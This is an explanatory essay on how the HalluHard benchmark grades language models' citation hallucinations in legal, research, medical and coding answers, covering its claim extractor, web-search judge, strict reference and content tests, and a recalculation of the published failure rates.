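### How reliable is the extractor?

Fan and colleagues tested the extractor on the ten research answers that two postgraduate students had also worked through by hand. It produced 128 claims:

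| Claims from the extractor | Number |
|---|---|
| Both students also found them | 120 |
| Only one student also found them | 4 |
| Valid, but neither student found them | 3 |
| Wrongly extracted | 1 |

The extractor missed none of the claims that the students found. That is a very good result, but the researchers themselves decided which of the disputed claims were valid, and the sample is small. Even if the 127 valid claims were independent, finding no misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.4%, by a standard rule of thumb. Fan and colleagues report no similar test for legal or medical answers. They had a person review 100 legal claims, but only to check the judge's verdicts, not whether the extractor had found every claim.

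VeriScore, which extracts checkable statements whether or not they have citations, has done worse. When Amatya and colleagues ran it twice on the same answers, it returned identical lists for fewer than half of them. Two of the researchers also reviewed 300 of the statements it extracted by hand and agreed that 24 were not claims. HalluHard's lists are probably more stable, because a citation is easier to recognise than a checkable fact, but Fan and colleagues don't report a repeat run that would confirm this.

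### Five claims per answer

To limit costs, HalluHard uses only 100 of the 250 seed questions in each of the legal, research and medical sets. It draws five claims at random from each answer, or takes all of them if there are fewer than five. With three answers per conversation, this gives at most 100 × 3 × 5 = 1,500 claims per model in each set.

Fan and colleagues also sample claims to make models comparable. A model can raise its share of supported claims by making fewer, less informative ones, a weakness that Min and colleagues acknowledge in FActScore. Drawing a fixed number of claims from each answer is meant to reduce this advantage.

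The sampling stops an answer with 40 claims from counting eight times as much as an answer with five. But it does little to stop a model from lowering its hallucination rate by saying less, because a random sample has, on average, the same share of hallucinations as the full answer. Suppose model A makes five claims, one of them hallucinated. Model B makes the same five and adds 15 that are more ambitious, seven of them hallucinated. A's rate is 20%, while B's is 40% if the judge checks all its claims and 40% on average if the judge checks a random five. A gets the better score even though it gives the user only four supported claims and B gives 12.

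SAFE's designers dealt with this by also rewarding the amount of supported information. If an answer contains T claims, of which S have support, and K is the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain, then:

- precision P = S / T
- recall R = min(1, S / K)
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With K = 12, model B scores 0.75 and model A 0.47. With K = 4, A scores 0.89 and B still scores 0.75, so the ranking depends on K, which the test's designers have to choose. Amatya and colleagues found that changing K could shift scores for identical answers by more than 0.1. HalluHard avoids this choice but does not measure how much information a model gives the user.

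The number of claims is not quite equal in practice either. In the legal set, Claude Opus 4.5 at its low reasoning setting supplied 1,184 claims, or 3.9 per answer, and had a hallucination rate of 46.2%. GPT-5.2 at its high setting supplied 1,477, or 4.9 per answer, and had a rate of 25.7%. GPT-5.2 made the fewest claims when run without reasoning, and its rate was highest at that setting, at 46.4%. These figures give no sign that brief answers had an advantage, but differences in reasoning could be masking one.

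Even with equal numbers of claims, some claims would be easier to get right than others. "*Hillmon* concerned letters" and the longer sentence in the invented answer each count as one claim, although the short version is much easier to get right. A model could also add well-known but irrelevant cases, since the printed rules do not require claims to be relevant. Amatya and colleagues found that removing irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported ones by 4 to 7 percentage points in biographies and 11 to 15 points in answers to general questions. Those figures are upper limits, because their filter also removed many relevant claims. Most of the models they tested were not set up to pad their answers, so a developer who trained a model to do well on HalluHard could probably gain more from padding.

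## How the judge finds and reads the evidence

For each claim, HalluHard's judge searches the web, downloads the documents that look most useful, and gives selected passages to a language model, which decides whether they support the claim. Fan and colleagues designed this procedure to overcome the limits of SAFE, the earlier automatic judge.

### SAFE and search snippets

Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE in 2024 along with the LongFact questions. SAFE splits an answer into self-contained facts. For each fact, a language model writes a search query and sends it to Serper, a service that returns Google results in machine-readable form. The model uses the results to write its next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the fact.

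SAFE runs all five searches for each fact, even if the first one finds enough evidence to judge it. Long answers usually contain hundreds of facts, as *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) points out, so the method is slow and expensive. Checking 200 facts would take 1,000 searches.

For each page, Serper returns only a snippet, the short extract shown with a search result. The search engine chooses this text to fit the query, and *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs* (2026) notes that website owners can restrict what the snippet shows. Snippets are popular because one search returns several of them, with no need to download or clean up pages. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), the researchers adapted a method for this reason, replacing its whole-page downloads with snippets.

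Fan and colleagues note that a judge relying on snippets can reject a true claim because the snippet leaves out the table, footnote or later section that supports it. The judge can also accept a false claim because an ambiguous phrase in the snippet seems to confirm it.

HalluHard's example concerns leptoquarks, hypothetical particles that would interact with both quarks and leptons (a family that includes electrons and muons). An answer cited a 2016 review by Doršner and colleagues for the claim that certain leptoquarks contribute to a rare decay in which a particle called a Bₛ meson turns into two muons. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets showed only that the paper was a general review of leptoquark physics. HalluHard's judge read the review, found that it discusses this decay and accepted the claim, which matched the human annotators' verdict.

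Missing context of this kind accounts for half of the cases in which HalluHard's judge was right about the content and SAFE was wrong. In the other half, the two judges differed in how closely a claim had to follow the source's wording. There were probably few such cases, since HalluHard's judge agreed with the annotators on content for 87.9% of claims and SAFE for 81.8%, a net difference of about seven claims in 120. This is only modest evidence that reading full texts improves the verdicts.

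*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) provides some support from tests of models that answer questions with a search tool. When open-weight models answered sports questions from snippets alone, 20.2% of their answers were out of date. The figure was 2.1% when they cited a page they had opened, but that is one answer out of 48. The models may also have opened pages mainly for certain kinds of question, so the difference may not come from reading the pages.

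### Searching and downloading

HalluHard's procedure for a single claim is as follows:

1. A language model called the planner writes a search query.
2. Serper returns five candidate sources.
3. The planner decides whether the evidence collected so far is enough to check the claim. If not, it refines the query and searches again, for up to five rounds.
4. In each round, the system also selects a few sources to read in full, typically up to two web pages and one PDF.
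5. The system downloads these sources, extracts their text, merges it and cuts it into blocks.
6. An embedding model picks out the most relevant blocks, up to about 1,500 words in all.
7. The judge model, GPT-5-mini with thinking switched on, compares the claim with these blocks and gives a verdict.
8. If it cannot decide, the claim goes to a model that searches the web for itself.

These limits allow up to 25 candidates, ten web pages and five PDFs per claim, although most claims should need far fewer. For the invented claim about *Hillmon*, the first search for the case name and citation would probably find the full opinion, and the planner could stop there. A claim that cites only an author and a year might take several rounds.

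The planner seems to decide whether to stop searching before it has seen any full text. Fan and colleagues describe the download as part of the next stage, so the planner probably has only titles and snippets. It could therefore stop after finding the right paper, and the download could then fail or return only an abstract.

Other recent fact-checkers search and read in similar ways. Models tested on *VeriTaS* (2026) can make up to five Serper searches per claim. They receive the snippets and, where the software can retrieve it, the full text of the top three results. The system in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) reads only the highest-ranked source it considers credible.

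*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also collects whole pages and criticizes earlier methods for relying on one-line snippets. To save time, a model first labels the claims it is almost certain about, and the system searches for evidence only on the rest. The version described in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses a confidence threshold of 0.995. HalluHard could not use this shortcut, because a model may be certain that a claim is true without knowing whether the cited source contains it.

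If an answer includes links, a checker can open them directly. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) did this for research reports by 14 models. For Claude Opus 4.5, 98.7% of the links worked and 95.7% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 76.8% of cases. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 98.3%, 92.3% and 58.8%. Checking only whether the links worked and the pages were relevant would have missed most of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.5 also does better than GPT-5.2 on content in HalluHard's research set when both can search, so the two models rank in the same order in two separate tests that check claims against the text of the sources.

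### Choosing 1,500 words

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. HalluHard uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to find the blocks closest in meaning to the claim. Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSciVerify*, use the same model to check scientific citations and give the formula for comparing a claim *c* with a passage *p*:

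similarity = (v_c · v_p) / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_p‖)

Here v_c and v_p are the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Fan and colleagues do not give a formula, but this is the usual one.

Selecting passages saves money and may also give better verdicts than supplying more text. Sadeghi and colleagues' system reads a paper's abstract first and uses the full text only if the abstract does not settle the question. On a test set of 91 claims, GPT-4 scored 82.2% with abstracts alone and 81.3% when it could also consult the full text. The complete system, which used GPT-5.4 for the abstracts and GPT-4 for passages chosen by embeddings, scored 86.7%, compared with 83.3% when a language model chose the passages. Each of these differences amounts to a few claims. The test set pairs each claim with an abstract, so it probably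 understates how much the rest of a paper can add.

The decisive passage may not be among the 1,500 words. If the judge has downloaded three 8,000-word documents, the limit lets through about 6% of the text. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) measured how often a system finds the right passage in biomedical papers where people had already marked it. The embedding model ranked it among the top three passages in only 52% of cases and among the top ten in 75%. Adding a second model to re-rank the candidates raised the top-three figure to 69%. A language model that read the whole paper did about as well, at 68%.

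HalluHard probably does better than 52%, because that test used passages of only three to five sentences and a different embedding model. But even with ten passages retrieved, the right one was missing a quarter of the time, and Fan and colleagues mention no re-ranking step.

Mocan and colleagues also measured what poor selection does to the verdicts. They gave several models the same 100 claims, once with the passages that people had marked and once with the three that their system had found:

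| Model | Correct verdicts with marked passages | Correct verdicts with retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62% | 52% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 64% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6-terra (medium reasoning) | 73% | 64% |

All three lost at least nine points, so a stronger judge model would not remove the problem. However, GPT-5.6-terra with retrieved passages did as well as the open-weight Nemotron with marked passages.

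Claims that contain several facts are especially difficult. Most of the invented *Hillmon* claim is about the letters, so the blocks that discuss them should get the highest similarity scores. The claim also mentions the order for a new trial, which is a short passage at the end of a long opinion and could easily score too low to be selected. The judge would then have no evidence for part of a correct claim.

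How the system splits the text also matters. Fixed blocks can separate a statement from the context a judge needs, as *SEEK* (2026) points out, and overly long blocks bring in irrelevant material. Fan and colleagues do not give their block length or report tests with other word limits. Their limit is not unusual, though. The checker in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) selects up to five blocks of 15 sentences, also about 1,500 words if a sentence averages 20. Sadeghi and colleagues allow two passages of 5,000 tokens (word fragments) each, or very roughly 7,500 words in total.

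Some fact-checkers have a separate verdict for evidence that does not address a claim. The instructions in *LLMpedia* (2026) call such evidence "insufficient" and reserve "refuted" for an explicit contradiction. HalluHard's final verdict does not make this distinction, so a supported claim can be judged a hallucination if the supporting passage is lost in selection. Selection can also let a wrong claim pass by leaving out the evidence against it. *SemanticCite* (2025) warns that checks based on abstracts miss caveats and contradictory findings elsewhere in a paper, and a 1,500-word selection could miss them too. Lost support is probably the more common problem, since every part of a claim needs support but only occasionally is there a caveat that would overturn it.

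### The fallback judge

If the selected blocks contain too little evidence for GPT-5-mini to reach a verdict, the system flags the claim and passes it to a language model with its own search tool. This model decides what to look up and which pages to read, so the 1,500-word limit no longer applies.

The fallback helps only if the first judge flags its evidence as inadequate, and models differ a lot in how often they do this. Sadeghi and colleagues gave four models abstracts that did not contain enough information to decide whether a claim was supported. GPT-5.4 flagged the problem in 81% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 56% and usually labeled the claim supported in the rest, so a judge like it would often fail to use the fallback when it was needed. GPT-5.4 also called the evidence insufficient for a third of the claims that the abstract did support, so a judge like it would often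 use the fallback unnecessarily. Sadeghi and colleagues did not test GPT-5-mini, and Fan and colleagues do not report how many claims reach the fallback.

One of HalluHard's legal examples suggests that the fallback does not catch every mistake. An answer cited *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a real decision from 2003, with the correct volume and page numbers. The judge found a copy of the opinion online but could not confirm those numbers, so it rejected the reference. Either the claim never reached the fallback, or the fallback also failed to confirm the numbers. When a human annotator reviewed 100 legal claims, insufficient search evidence was the most common reason for the judge's errors about references.

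### Cost and time

Fan and colleagues measured the time and cost of running the judge on ten research answers containing about 120 claims. The Serper searches cost about $0.11, and the rest of the cost came from GPT-5-mini. At that rate, the searches for a full set of 1,500 claims would cost about $1.40, though the paper does not give this figure. They also tested a judge that leaves all the searching and reading to an OpenAI model with web search. HalluHard's judge took roughly as long, cost about a third as much, and agreed slightly more often with the human annotators on content.

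Downloading is probably one of the slower steps. In Mocan and colleagues' system, the median running time was about 11 minutes per manuscript, and finding and downloading the cited papers usually took more than 65% of the running time.

Checking all the claims in an answer at once is much faster. *VeriFastScore* does this with a small model trained for the purpose and runs 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, the claim-by-claim checker it imitates. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.94 for whole systems but only 0.80 for individual answers. That might be good enough for ranking models, but it would be less suitable for HalluHard, which requires a verdict on each citation.

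### Sources the judge cannot read

Graders often cannot open the academic papers that an answer cites. Tests of citation support usually assume that they can open the cited pages, as *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out. Mocan and colleagues looked for free copies of 992 references from 23 papers and retrieved a PDF for 57.6% of them. The rate was 86% in computer science and physics, 52% in mathematics and 35% in biomedicine. Of the 421 references that their system failed to retrieve, 231 had no free copy on the web, but 113 had one that the system missed. About 7% of the PDFs it downloaded were not the cited work.

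Sadeghi and colleagues did better with a different set of 412 scientific papers, obtaining the full text of 80.8% and the abstract of 94.9%. HalluHard's success rate may differ from both, since it relies on a general search engine while these systems also query academic databases. Fan and colleagues do not report how often their judge obtains the full text.

HalluHard's research and medical questions come from freely available documents, but the target model can cite subscription journals. A blocked page does not count against the model. However, many publishers show the abstract for free and charge for the rest. Such a page loads without an error, so the judge may conclude that the source does not support a detail that is in the paid part.

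The hallucination rates give no sign that closed medical journals distort the results much. If they did, we might expect much higher rates in medicine than in the research set, but the two are close for most models. For example, GPT-5.2-thinking without search had rates of 74.0% in medicine and 75.3% in research. The comparison is rough because the questions differ.

The system extracts only the text from a PDF, so even when the PDF is freely available, the judge cannot read a value that appears only in a graph.

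The results with search cover only GPT-5.2-thinking and Claude Opus 4.5, also because of access problems. The Gemini links that the judge could not open came from Google's Vertex AI Search.

HalluHard searches the live web, where pages change and disappear. *VeriFact* (2025) released complete copies of the web pages it retrieved so that later researchers could check answers against the same evidence. Without such an archive, rerunning HalluHard's judge on the same answers could produce different verdicts.

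## How the judge tests the source and the content

After the system selects about 1,500 words of evidence for a claim, the judge model applies two tests. For reference grounding, it checks that the cited source exists and that the details in the citation are correct. For content grounding, it checks that the source supports what the answer attributes to it. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination.

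Fan and colleagues print the judge's instructions for legal claims and describe the research and medical versions as similar. Legal citations contain many details in one line, so the judge probably has more to check in the legal set than in the other two.

### Checking the citation

One sample citation in the instructions is *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954), a US Supreme Court decision on school segregation. It gives the names of the parties, the volume (347) and series (U.S.) of the law reports that contain the decision, the first page (483) and the year. The judge must find a real record of the case online and check each of these details against it, including the order of the parties' names. If a citation also gives the court, a docket number or a pinpoint (the exact page or paragraph that supports the statement), the judge must confirm those too.

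For a statute, the details include the jurisdiction, the name of the code, the section and subsection, and the edition if the model gives one. For a book or article, they include the author, title, publication, year, volume, issue and pages. The judge should prefer official court websites and official collections of statutes, and it can use reputable legal databases such as CourtListener and Justia for secondary confirmation.

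Suppose a model describes the *Brown* ruling correctly but gives the year as 1955. The reference fails, even though the rest of the citation is right, because Fan and colleagues allow no partial credit. The judge may note what the model probably meant, but it may not grade the citation as if the model had written 1954.

The mistake matters because the Supreme Court issued a second decision called *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1955, about how schools should carry out desegregation. The citation's volume and page lead to the 1954 decision, but its name and year lead to the later one. A judge that repaired the citation would have to guess which decision the model was citing. Fan and colleagues avoid this by making a reference fail if its details point to different records, or if several records fit and the judge cannot tell which is right. A citation of *Brown v. Board of Education* with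 no numbers or date could therefore fail for ambiguity.

The judge treats a detail it cannot verify the same way as a wrong one. It rejected *Chapa*, a real decision, because it could not confirm the volume and page numbers. The judge can therefore mark a correct citation as a hallucination if its search is incomplete, or if a guideline has been updated and the year in the citation no longer matches the page it finds.

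Longer citations are more likely to fail. If, for example, a model got each detail right 98% of the time, independently of the others, a citation with the five details in *Brown* would fail 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, of the time. With a court and a pinpoint added, it would fail about 13% of the time. As with claims that contain several facts, the real increase is probably smaller.

HalluHard instructs the target model to give pinpoints in the legal set, but the judge checks a pinpoint only if there is one. A model that follows the instruction therefore takes a harder test than one that ignores it, which affects comparisons between models. But leaving out too much detail is also risky, since a bare name or an author and a year may fit more than one source. Fan and colleagues do not report which details cause most of the reference failures.

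### Checking the description

If the reference passes, the judge checks whether the source fully supports the answer's description. Partial support counts as failure. The judge may accept a paraphrase only if it is clearly equivalent to the original and adds no detail or certainty. The judge may not infer anything the source does not state.

As an example, an invented guideline contains two sentences: "The drug may reduce the risk of stroke in adults over 65. The maximum daily dose is 2 mg per kilogram of body weight." The table applies the rules to five descriptions a model might give.

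| Description in the answer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The drug may lower the risk of stroke in adults older than 65. | Pass | It is an equivalent paraphrase |
| The drug lowers the risk of stroke in adults over 65. | Fail | It is more certain than the guideline |
| The drug may reduce the risk of stroke in adults. | Fail | It covers younger adults, whom the guideline does not mention |
| The drug may reduce the risk of stroke and heart attack in adults over 65. | Fail | The guideline does not mention heart attacks |
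| A patient who weighs 70 kg can take up to 140 mg a day. | Unclear | The figure follows from the guideline but does not appear in it |

A doctor might ask a chatbot for the dose for the 70 kg patient, and anyone can check the multiplication. A judge that applies the ban on inference literally would reject the calculated dose, while another might accept it as an equivalent paraphrase. The printed instructions do not mention arithmetic, so the result could vary from claim to claim.

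The verdict can also depend on which document the judge reads. For legal claims, it may use the text of the opinion, the text of the statute or an "authoritative summary". Suppose a model writes, correctly, that the Supreme Court decided *Brown* unanimously. The opinion names Chief Justice Warren as its author but gives no vote count, so a judge with only that text would have to infer the vote from the absence of a dissent. Oyez, another of the databases that Fan and colleagues recommend, lists the votes of all nine justices, so a judge that opened its page could accept the claim without that inference.

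The verdict does not separate contradictions from missing support. A researcher could separate the two using the short explanation that the judge writes with each verdict, but Fan and colleagues publish only the combined figure.

### The SimpleQA claim, part by part

Fan and colleagues illustrate the tests with the claim about SimpleQA from the sample conversation. The model writes that SimpleQA gathers challenging, fact-seeking questions covering diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge, and cites "Wei et al., 2024".

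The judge accepts the reference, although the model in the sample conversation uses "Wei et al., 2024" for two papers, one that introduced SimpleQA and another that introduced LongFact and SAFE. Fan and colleagues label them 2024a and 2024b in their own reference list. The judge presumably had more than an author and a year to identify the paper, since the claim names SimpleQA and HalluHard's website shows the full title of the right paper next to it.

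That paper is by Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. The description has four parts, and the paper supports three of them:

| Part of the description | Relevant content of the paper | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging | Question writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI model answers was wrong | Yes |
| Fact-seeking | The abstract uses the same term | Yes |
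| Diverse topics | The 4,326 questions cover science, politics, art, geography, television and other subjects | Yes |
| Time-sensitive knowledge | The answers must not change over time | No |

The paper says explicitly that answers must not change over time. Question writers could not simply ask who Meredith's partner is in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, because the answer could change with a new season, so they had to name the season. A second person then answered each question and judged whether its answer would stay the same, and the researchers removed questions that failed this check. The paper mentions a different benchmark, FreshQA, as a test of fast-changing knowledge, and "time-sensitive" would have been a fair description of FreshQA.

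Fan and colleagues call the content "partially fabricated", and under their rules the whole claim counts as a hallucination. Without the words "and time-sensitive knowledge", the claim would have passed. By the earlier calculation, a four-part claim like this one fails about 34% of the time if each part is right 90% of the time.

The judge accepts the description of SimpleQA as "challenging" because it compares the claim with the paper. In 2024, GPT-4o answered only 38.2% of the questions correctly. Models with web search have since come close to the maximum score, so the description is now out of date for the best models, but a model that repeats it still reports the paper accurately.

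The example also shows when reading the full text matters. The abstract mentions neither the range of topics nor the rule about answers changing. A judge that had only the abstract would still have rejected the claim, finding no support for "time-sensitive knowledge", but it would also have rejected the corrected version because the abstract doesn't support "diverse topics".

### Combining the two tests

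For each claim, the judge returns the name of the source, the result of each test with a short explanation, and a yes or no on whether the claim is a hallucination and whether it is an abstention. The results combine as follows:

| Situation | Reference | Content | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The citation is correct, and the source supports the whole description | Yes | Yes | No |
| The citation is correct, but the source does not support the whole description | Yes | No | Yes |
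| The citation is wrong, ambiguous or impossible to verify | No | No, automatically | Yes |
| The citation is correct, but the answer attributes nothing to the source | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| The model abstains | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| A technical problem blocks access to the source | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |

The extractor should already have removed abstentions and sources to which the answer attributes nothing, so the judge should rarely see either.

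If the reference fails, the judge does not examine the description. It must record that the content "cannot be attributed to a verified source" and mark it as failed. This makes sense for an invented source, which has no text to compare with the description, but less sense for *Brown* with the wrong year. The judge must record a content failure there even though it could open the 1954 opinion and see that the description is accurate.

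The automatic failure affects the separate failure rate for content. It does not affect the hallucination rate, because a failed reference is enough to make the claim a hallucination.

### Which test do models fail more often?

Fan and colleagues conclude that content failures are "far more common" than reference failures for every model and in every subject area. They publish separate rates only for the research set, and only for GPT-5.2-thinking and Claude Opus 4.5, two models from late 2025:

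| Model | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

The gap is wide in all four rows, but part of it comes from the automatic rule that every reference failure also counts as a content failure. The content rate therefore cannot be lower than the reference rate. For example, a model that invented 40% of its sources and described the rest perfectly would have a 40% failure rate in both columns, so it would seem equally bad at describing sources.

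To remove this effect, we can look only at claims whose reference passed. Let R be the percentage of claims that failed on the reference and C the percentage that failed on content. If the judge applied the rule as printed, C includes all of R, and the content failure rate among claims with a valid source is

(C − R) / (100 − R)

For GPT-5.2-thinking without search, this is (73.8 − 28.1) / (100 − 28.1), or about 64%. The next table gives the results for all four configurations. Fan and colleagues do not report these figures, which are calculated from their published rates.

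| Model | Valid source but failed content, per 100 claims | Content failure rate among claims with a valid source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 45.7 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 45.2 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.3 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 22.5 | 24% |

The calculation assumes that the judge also followed the rule in the research set, although the printed instructions are for legal claims. The overall hallucination rates suggest that it mostly did. If H is the percentage of claims that failed at least one test, then R + C − H is the percentage that failed both. For GPT-5.2-thinking without search, 28.1% of claims failed the reference test and H is 75.3%, so 26.6% failed both tests. For Claude Opus 4.5 without search, 38.6% failed the reference test and 38.5% failed both. The overlap might have been large even without the rule, since an invented source cannot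 support anything, but some of the failed references were presumably errors in citing real sources, which could have supported the claims.

The rate of content failure among claims with a valid source can also be calculated without the assumption. A hallucinated claim with a valid source must have failed on content, so the rate is (H − R) / (100 − R). This gives 66% without search and 49% with search for GPT-5.2-thinking, and 74% and 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are so close to those in the table that the choice of method hardly matters.

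Fan and colleagues' conclusion is clearly right for models with search. GPT-5.2-thinking misdescribed a valid source about seven times as often as it gave a faulty reference, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so about three times as often. The conclusion is less certain for models without search. In the published rates for Claude Opus 4.5, content failures are more than twice as common as reference failures. Excluding the automatic failures, there are 45.3 content failures and 38.6 reference failures per 100 claims, so a user would encounter the two almost equally often.

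A model can misdescribe a valid source only after it has cited one. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked from memory and got the reference right, it still misdescribed the source about three times in four. Describing a source was therefore much harder for it than citing one, even though it made about as many errors of each kind.

### Why descriptions fail

Fan and colleagues suggest that a model learns a paper's title better than its details because the title appears far more often in the training data. Titles are repeated across the web, in places such as reference lists and search pages, while the details of a paper's methods and results may appear only in the paper itself. They think the same applies to code, where function names are common online but detailed descriptions of what the functions do are less so.

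This is plausible, and the research set could be used to test it. Half of its questions come from well-known papers and half from niche ones. Other researchers often summarise and discuss well-known papers, so a model should be better at describing their contents. Fan and colleagues do not publish separate results for the two halves. Even if they did, the comparison would be rough, because the target model can cite a well-known paper when answering a question based on a niche one.

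With web search, a model can look up details instead of recalling them, but it must be able to open the source. Fan and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to PDFs that the models could not open. They think Claude does better than GPT because it uses encyclopedic sources more.

The recalculated figures fit both explanations. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking's reference failures fell by 21.7 per 100 claims, but claims that misdescribed a valid source hardly changed, from 45.7 to 45.2 per 100. Almost all of the improvement in its hallucination rate therefore came from better references, as we would expect if search gave the model correct titles and authors but not the text of the papers. For Claude Opus 4.5, claims that misdescribed a valid source fell by half, from 45.3 to 22.5 per 100, as we might expect if it relied more on ordinary web pages that it could read.

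Search still improved GPT's descriptions. Because far more of its references were valid, the share of valid sources that it misdescribed fell from about 64% to 48%, and the number of claims that passed both tests rose from roughly 25 to 47 per 100. The evidence for the PDF explanation is indirect. Comparing the failure rates for claims that cite PDFs and claims that cite web pages would test it more directly, but Fan and colleagues do not report that comparison.

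The tests themselves may also contribute to the gap. A research citation sometimes gives only an author and a year, while the description attached to it can contain several facts, all of which must be right. A model that was equally reliable on every detail would then fail the content test more often than the source test.

### Is an exact match too much to ask?

The main argument for a strict reference test is that some readers, such as lawyers, need exact citations. A bad citation in a court filing can harm the client as well as the lawyer. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a lawyer who admitted citing one nonexistent case in a motion. The judge ordered him to pay $250, referred him to the court's committee on professional conduct, and struck the motions for preliminary approval of the settlement without permission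 to refile them.

Expert witnesses face similar risks. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) describes a case in which a court found several hallucinated citations, considered the expert's opinions inherently unreliable, and excluded his report. The plaintiff had submitted the report to oppose a motion for summary judgment, which asks a court to decide a case without a trial. The plaintiff's lawyer eventually conceded that two AI tools had generated the inaccurate citations.

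These cases are good reasons to catch invented sources, but even a much more lenient test would catch a nonexistent case. It is harder to decide how to treat a real source with an error in its citation. A 2025 dispute closely resembles this problem. It concerned a declaration that Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, submitted in a copyright lawsuit that music publishers brought against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that one of her citations had the correct link, volume, page numbers and year but a false author and title.

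The errors came from Claude, Anthropic's own model. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Admits AI Caused Miscite in Expert Report in IP Suit* (2025), a lawyer on the company's team had asked Claude for a properly formatted citation, and Anthropic called the result an "honest citation mistake". PYMNTS reported that the lawyer also said the underlying research was real and supported the company's position.

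HalluHard's judge would reject this reference because of the author and title. It would then mark the content as failed without comparing it with the article and count the claim as a hallucination, the same result it would give if the article didn't exist.

The court's response partly supports both sides. At a hearing, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen saw "a world of a difference" between a missed citation and an AI-generated hallucination, so she evidently thought the kind of error mattered. But although the article was real, she later struck the paragraph that cited it and found that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Partly Strikes Anthropic Expert’s Report, Citing AI Error* (2025).

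Requiring an exact match also makes grading simpler, because the judge does not have to decide how many errors a citation may contain before it stops referring to the source. The rule largely prevents the judge from giving a model credit for an invented paper. Academic titles often resemble one another, so a search for an invented paper may turn up a real one with a similar title and overlapping authors, and a lenient judge might treat the differences as slips.

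The case against reporting slips and inventions together is that they are different problems. A reader can usually find a real article despite a wrong year, especially if the citation includes a working link, but can't find an article that doesn't exist. The remedies also differ. A developer could correct many wrong years and page numbers by having the model look up each citation in a database. If the source is invented, the lookup can only show that it is missing, and the model would then have to find a real source or drop the claim. Fan and colleagues' reasons for excluding retrieval errors from their definition would also favor reporting slips and inventions separately.

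A standard that suits a court filing may be too strict for research. Someone who wants to read a journal article needs its title and authors much more than its last page number. The judge rejected one citation whose page range ended at 644 instead of 645, although the human annotators had accepted it.

The published rates allow a rough estimate of how much this strictness matters in the research set. Suppose every failed reference was a harmless slip, and the real sources supported the attached descriptions as often as they did for the other claims. A lenient judge would then have found hallucination rates equal to the content failure rates among claims with a valid source:

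| Model | Published hallucination rate | Rate if every reference failure was a harmless slip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 75.3% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 52.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 24% |

The rates fall by about 10 percentage points without search and by 3 to 5 points with it. Many of the failed references were probably invented, which would make the real effect smaller. It could be larger only if the descriptions attached to faulty citations were unusually accurate. Either way, the content test's requirement of full support contributes more to the high rates in the research set than the strict reference test does, because most of the remaining hallucinations come from the content test. The legal set could be different because its citations contain more details that can be wrong, but we can't repeat the calculation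 for it without separate failure rates.

Fan and colleagues could distinguish citation errors from invented sources without giving up the exact-match rule. They already instruct the judge to list the mismatched details, such as "year mismatch", whenever it rejects a reference. With little extra work, they could probably use these explanations to separate sources the judge could not find from sources it found but the model had cited incorrectly. A lawyer could still use the strict total, while a researcher could see how many of the cited papers were real.

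## How code answers are graded

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge has no document to compare them with. It can look up packages and functions on the web, but checking each one separately causes errors when an answer defines its own functions. Suppose an answer defines a function called `load_orders` and calls it later. A judge that received only the call would search for `load_orders`, find no library that contains it, and record a hallucination.

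Fan and colleagues therefore skip the extractor for code. GPT-5-mini, with web search, checks whether the full answer contains a hallucination. They released this as a separate mode, `coding_direct`, alongside the claim-based judge.

The printed judge prompt includes only one answer, without the rest of the conversation. If the model's third answer calls `load_orders`, a function defined in its first, the judge may mistake the function for a made-up one. This is probably not a large problem, because such mistakes would raise the hallucination rate in later turns, and in coding the rate falls.

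### Three types of hallucination

A package is a bundle of published code that programmers can reuse. They install it on their computer, import it into a program and then call its functions, often with arguments, which are the inputs a function accepts. Fan and colleagues look for a hallucination at each of these steps:

- **Installation:** the answer tells the user to install a package that does not exist.
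- **Import:** the code imports a package or module that does not exist.
- **Function use:** the code calls a function, or supplies an argument, that does not exist.

For example, a model writing Python code to store a password safely might begin with `import securehashlib`, which sounds right but is not a real package. *Delulu*, a benchmark for code hallucinations (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of an invented function. A model working with pandas, a Python library for tables, writes `df.remove_nulls()` to delete missing values, but the real function is called `dropna`.

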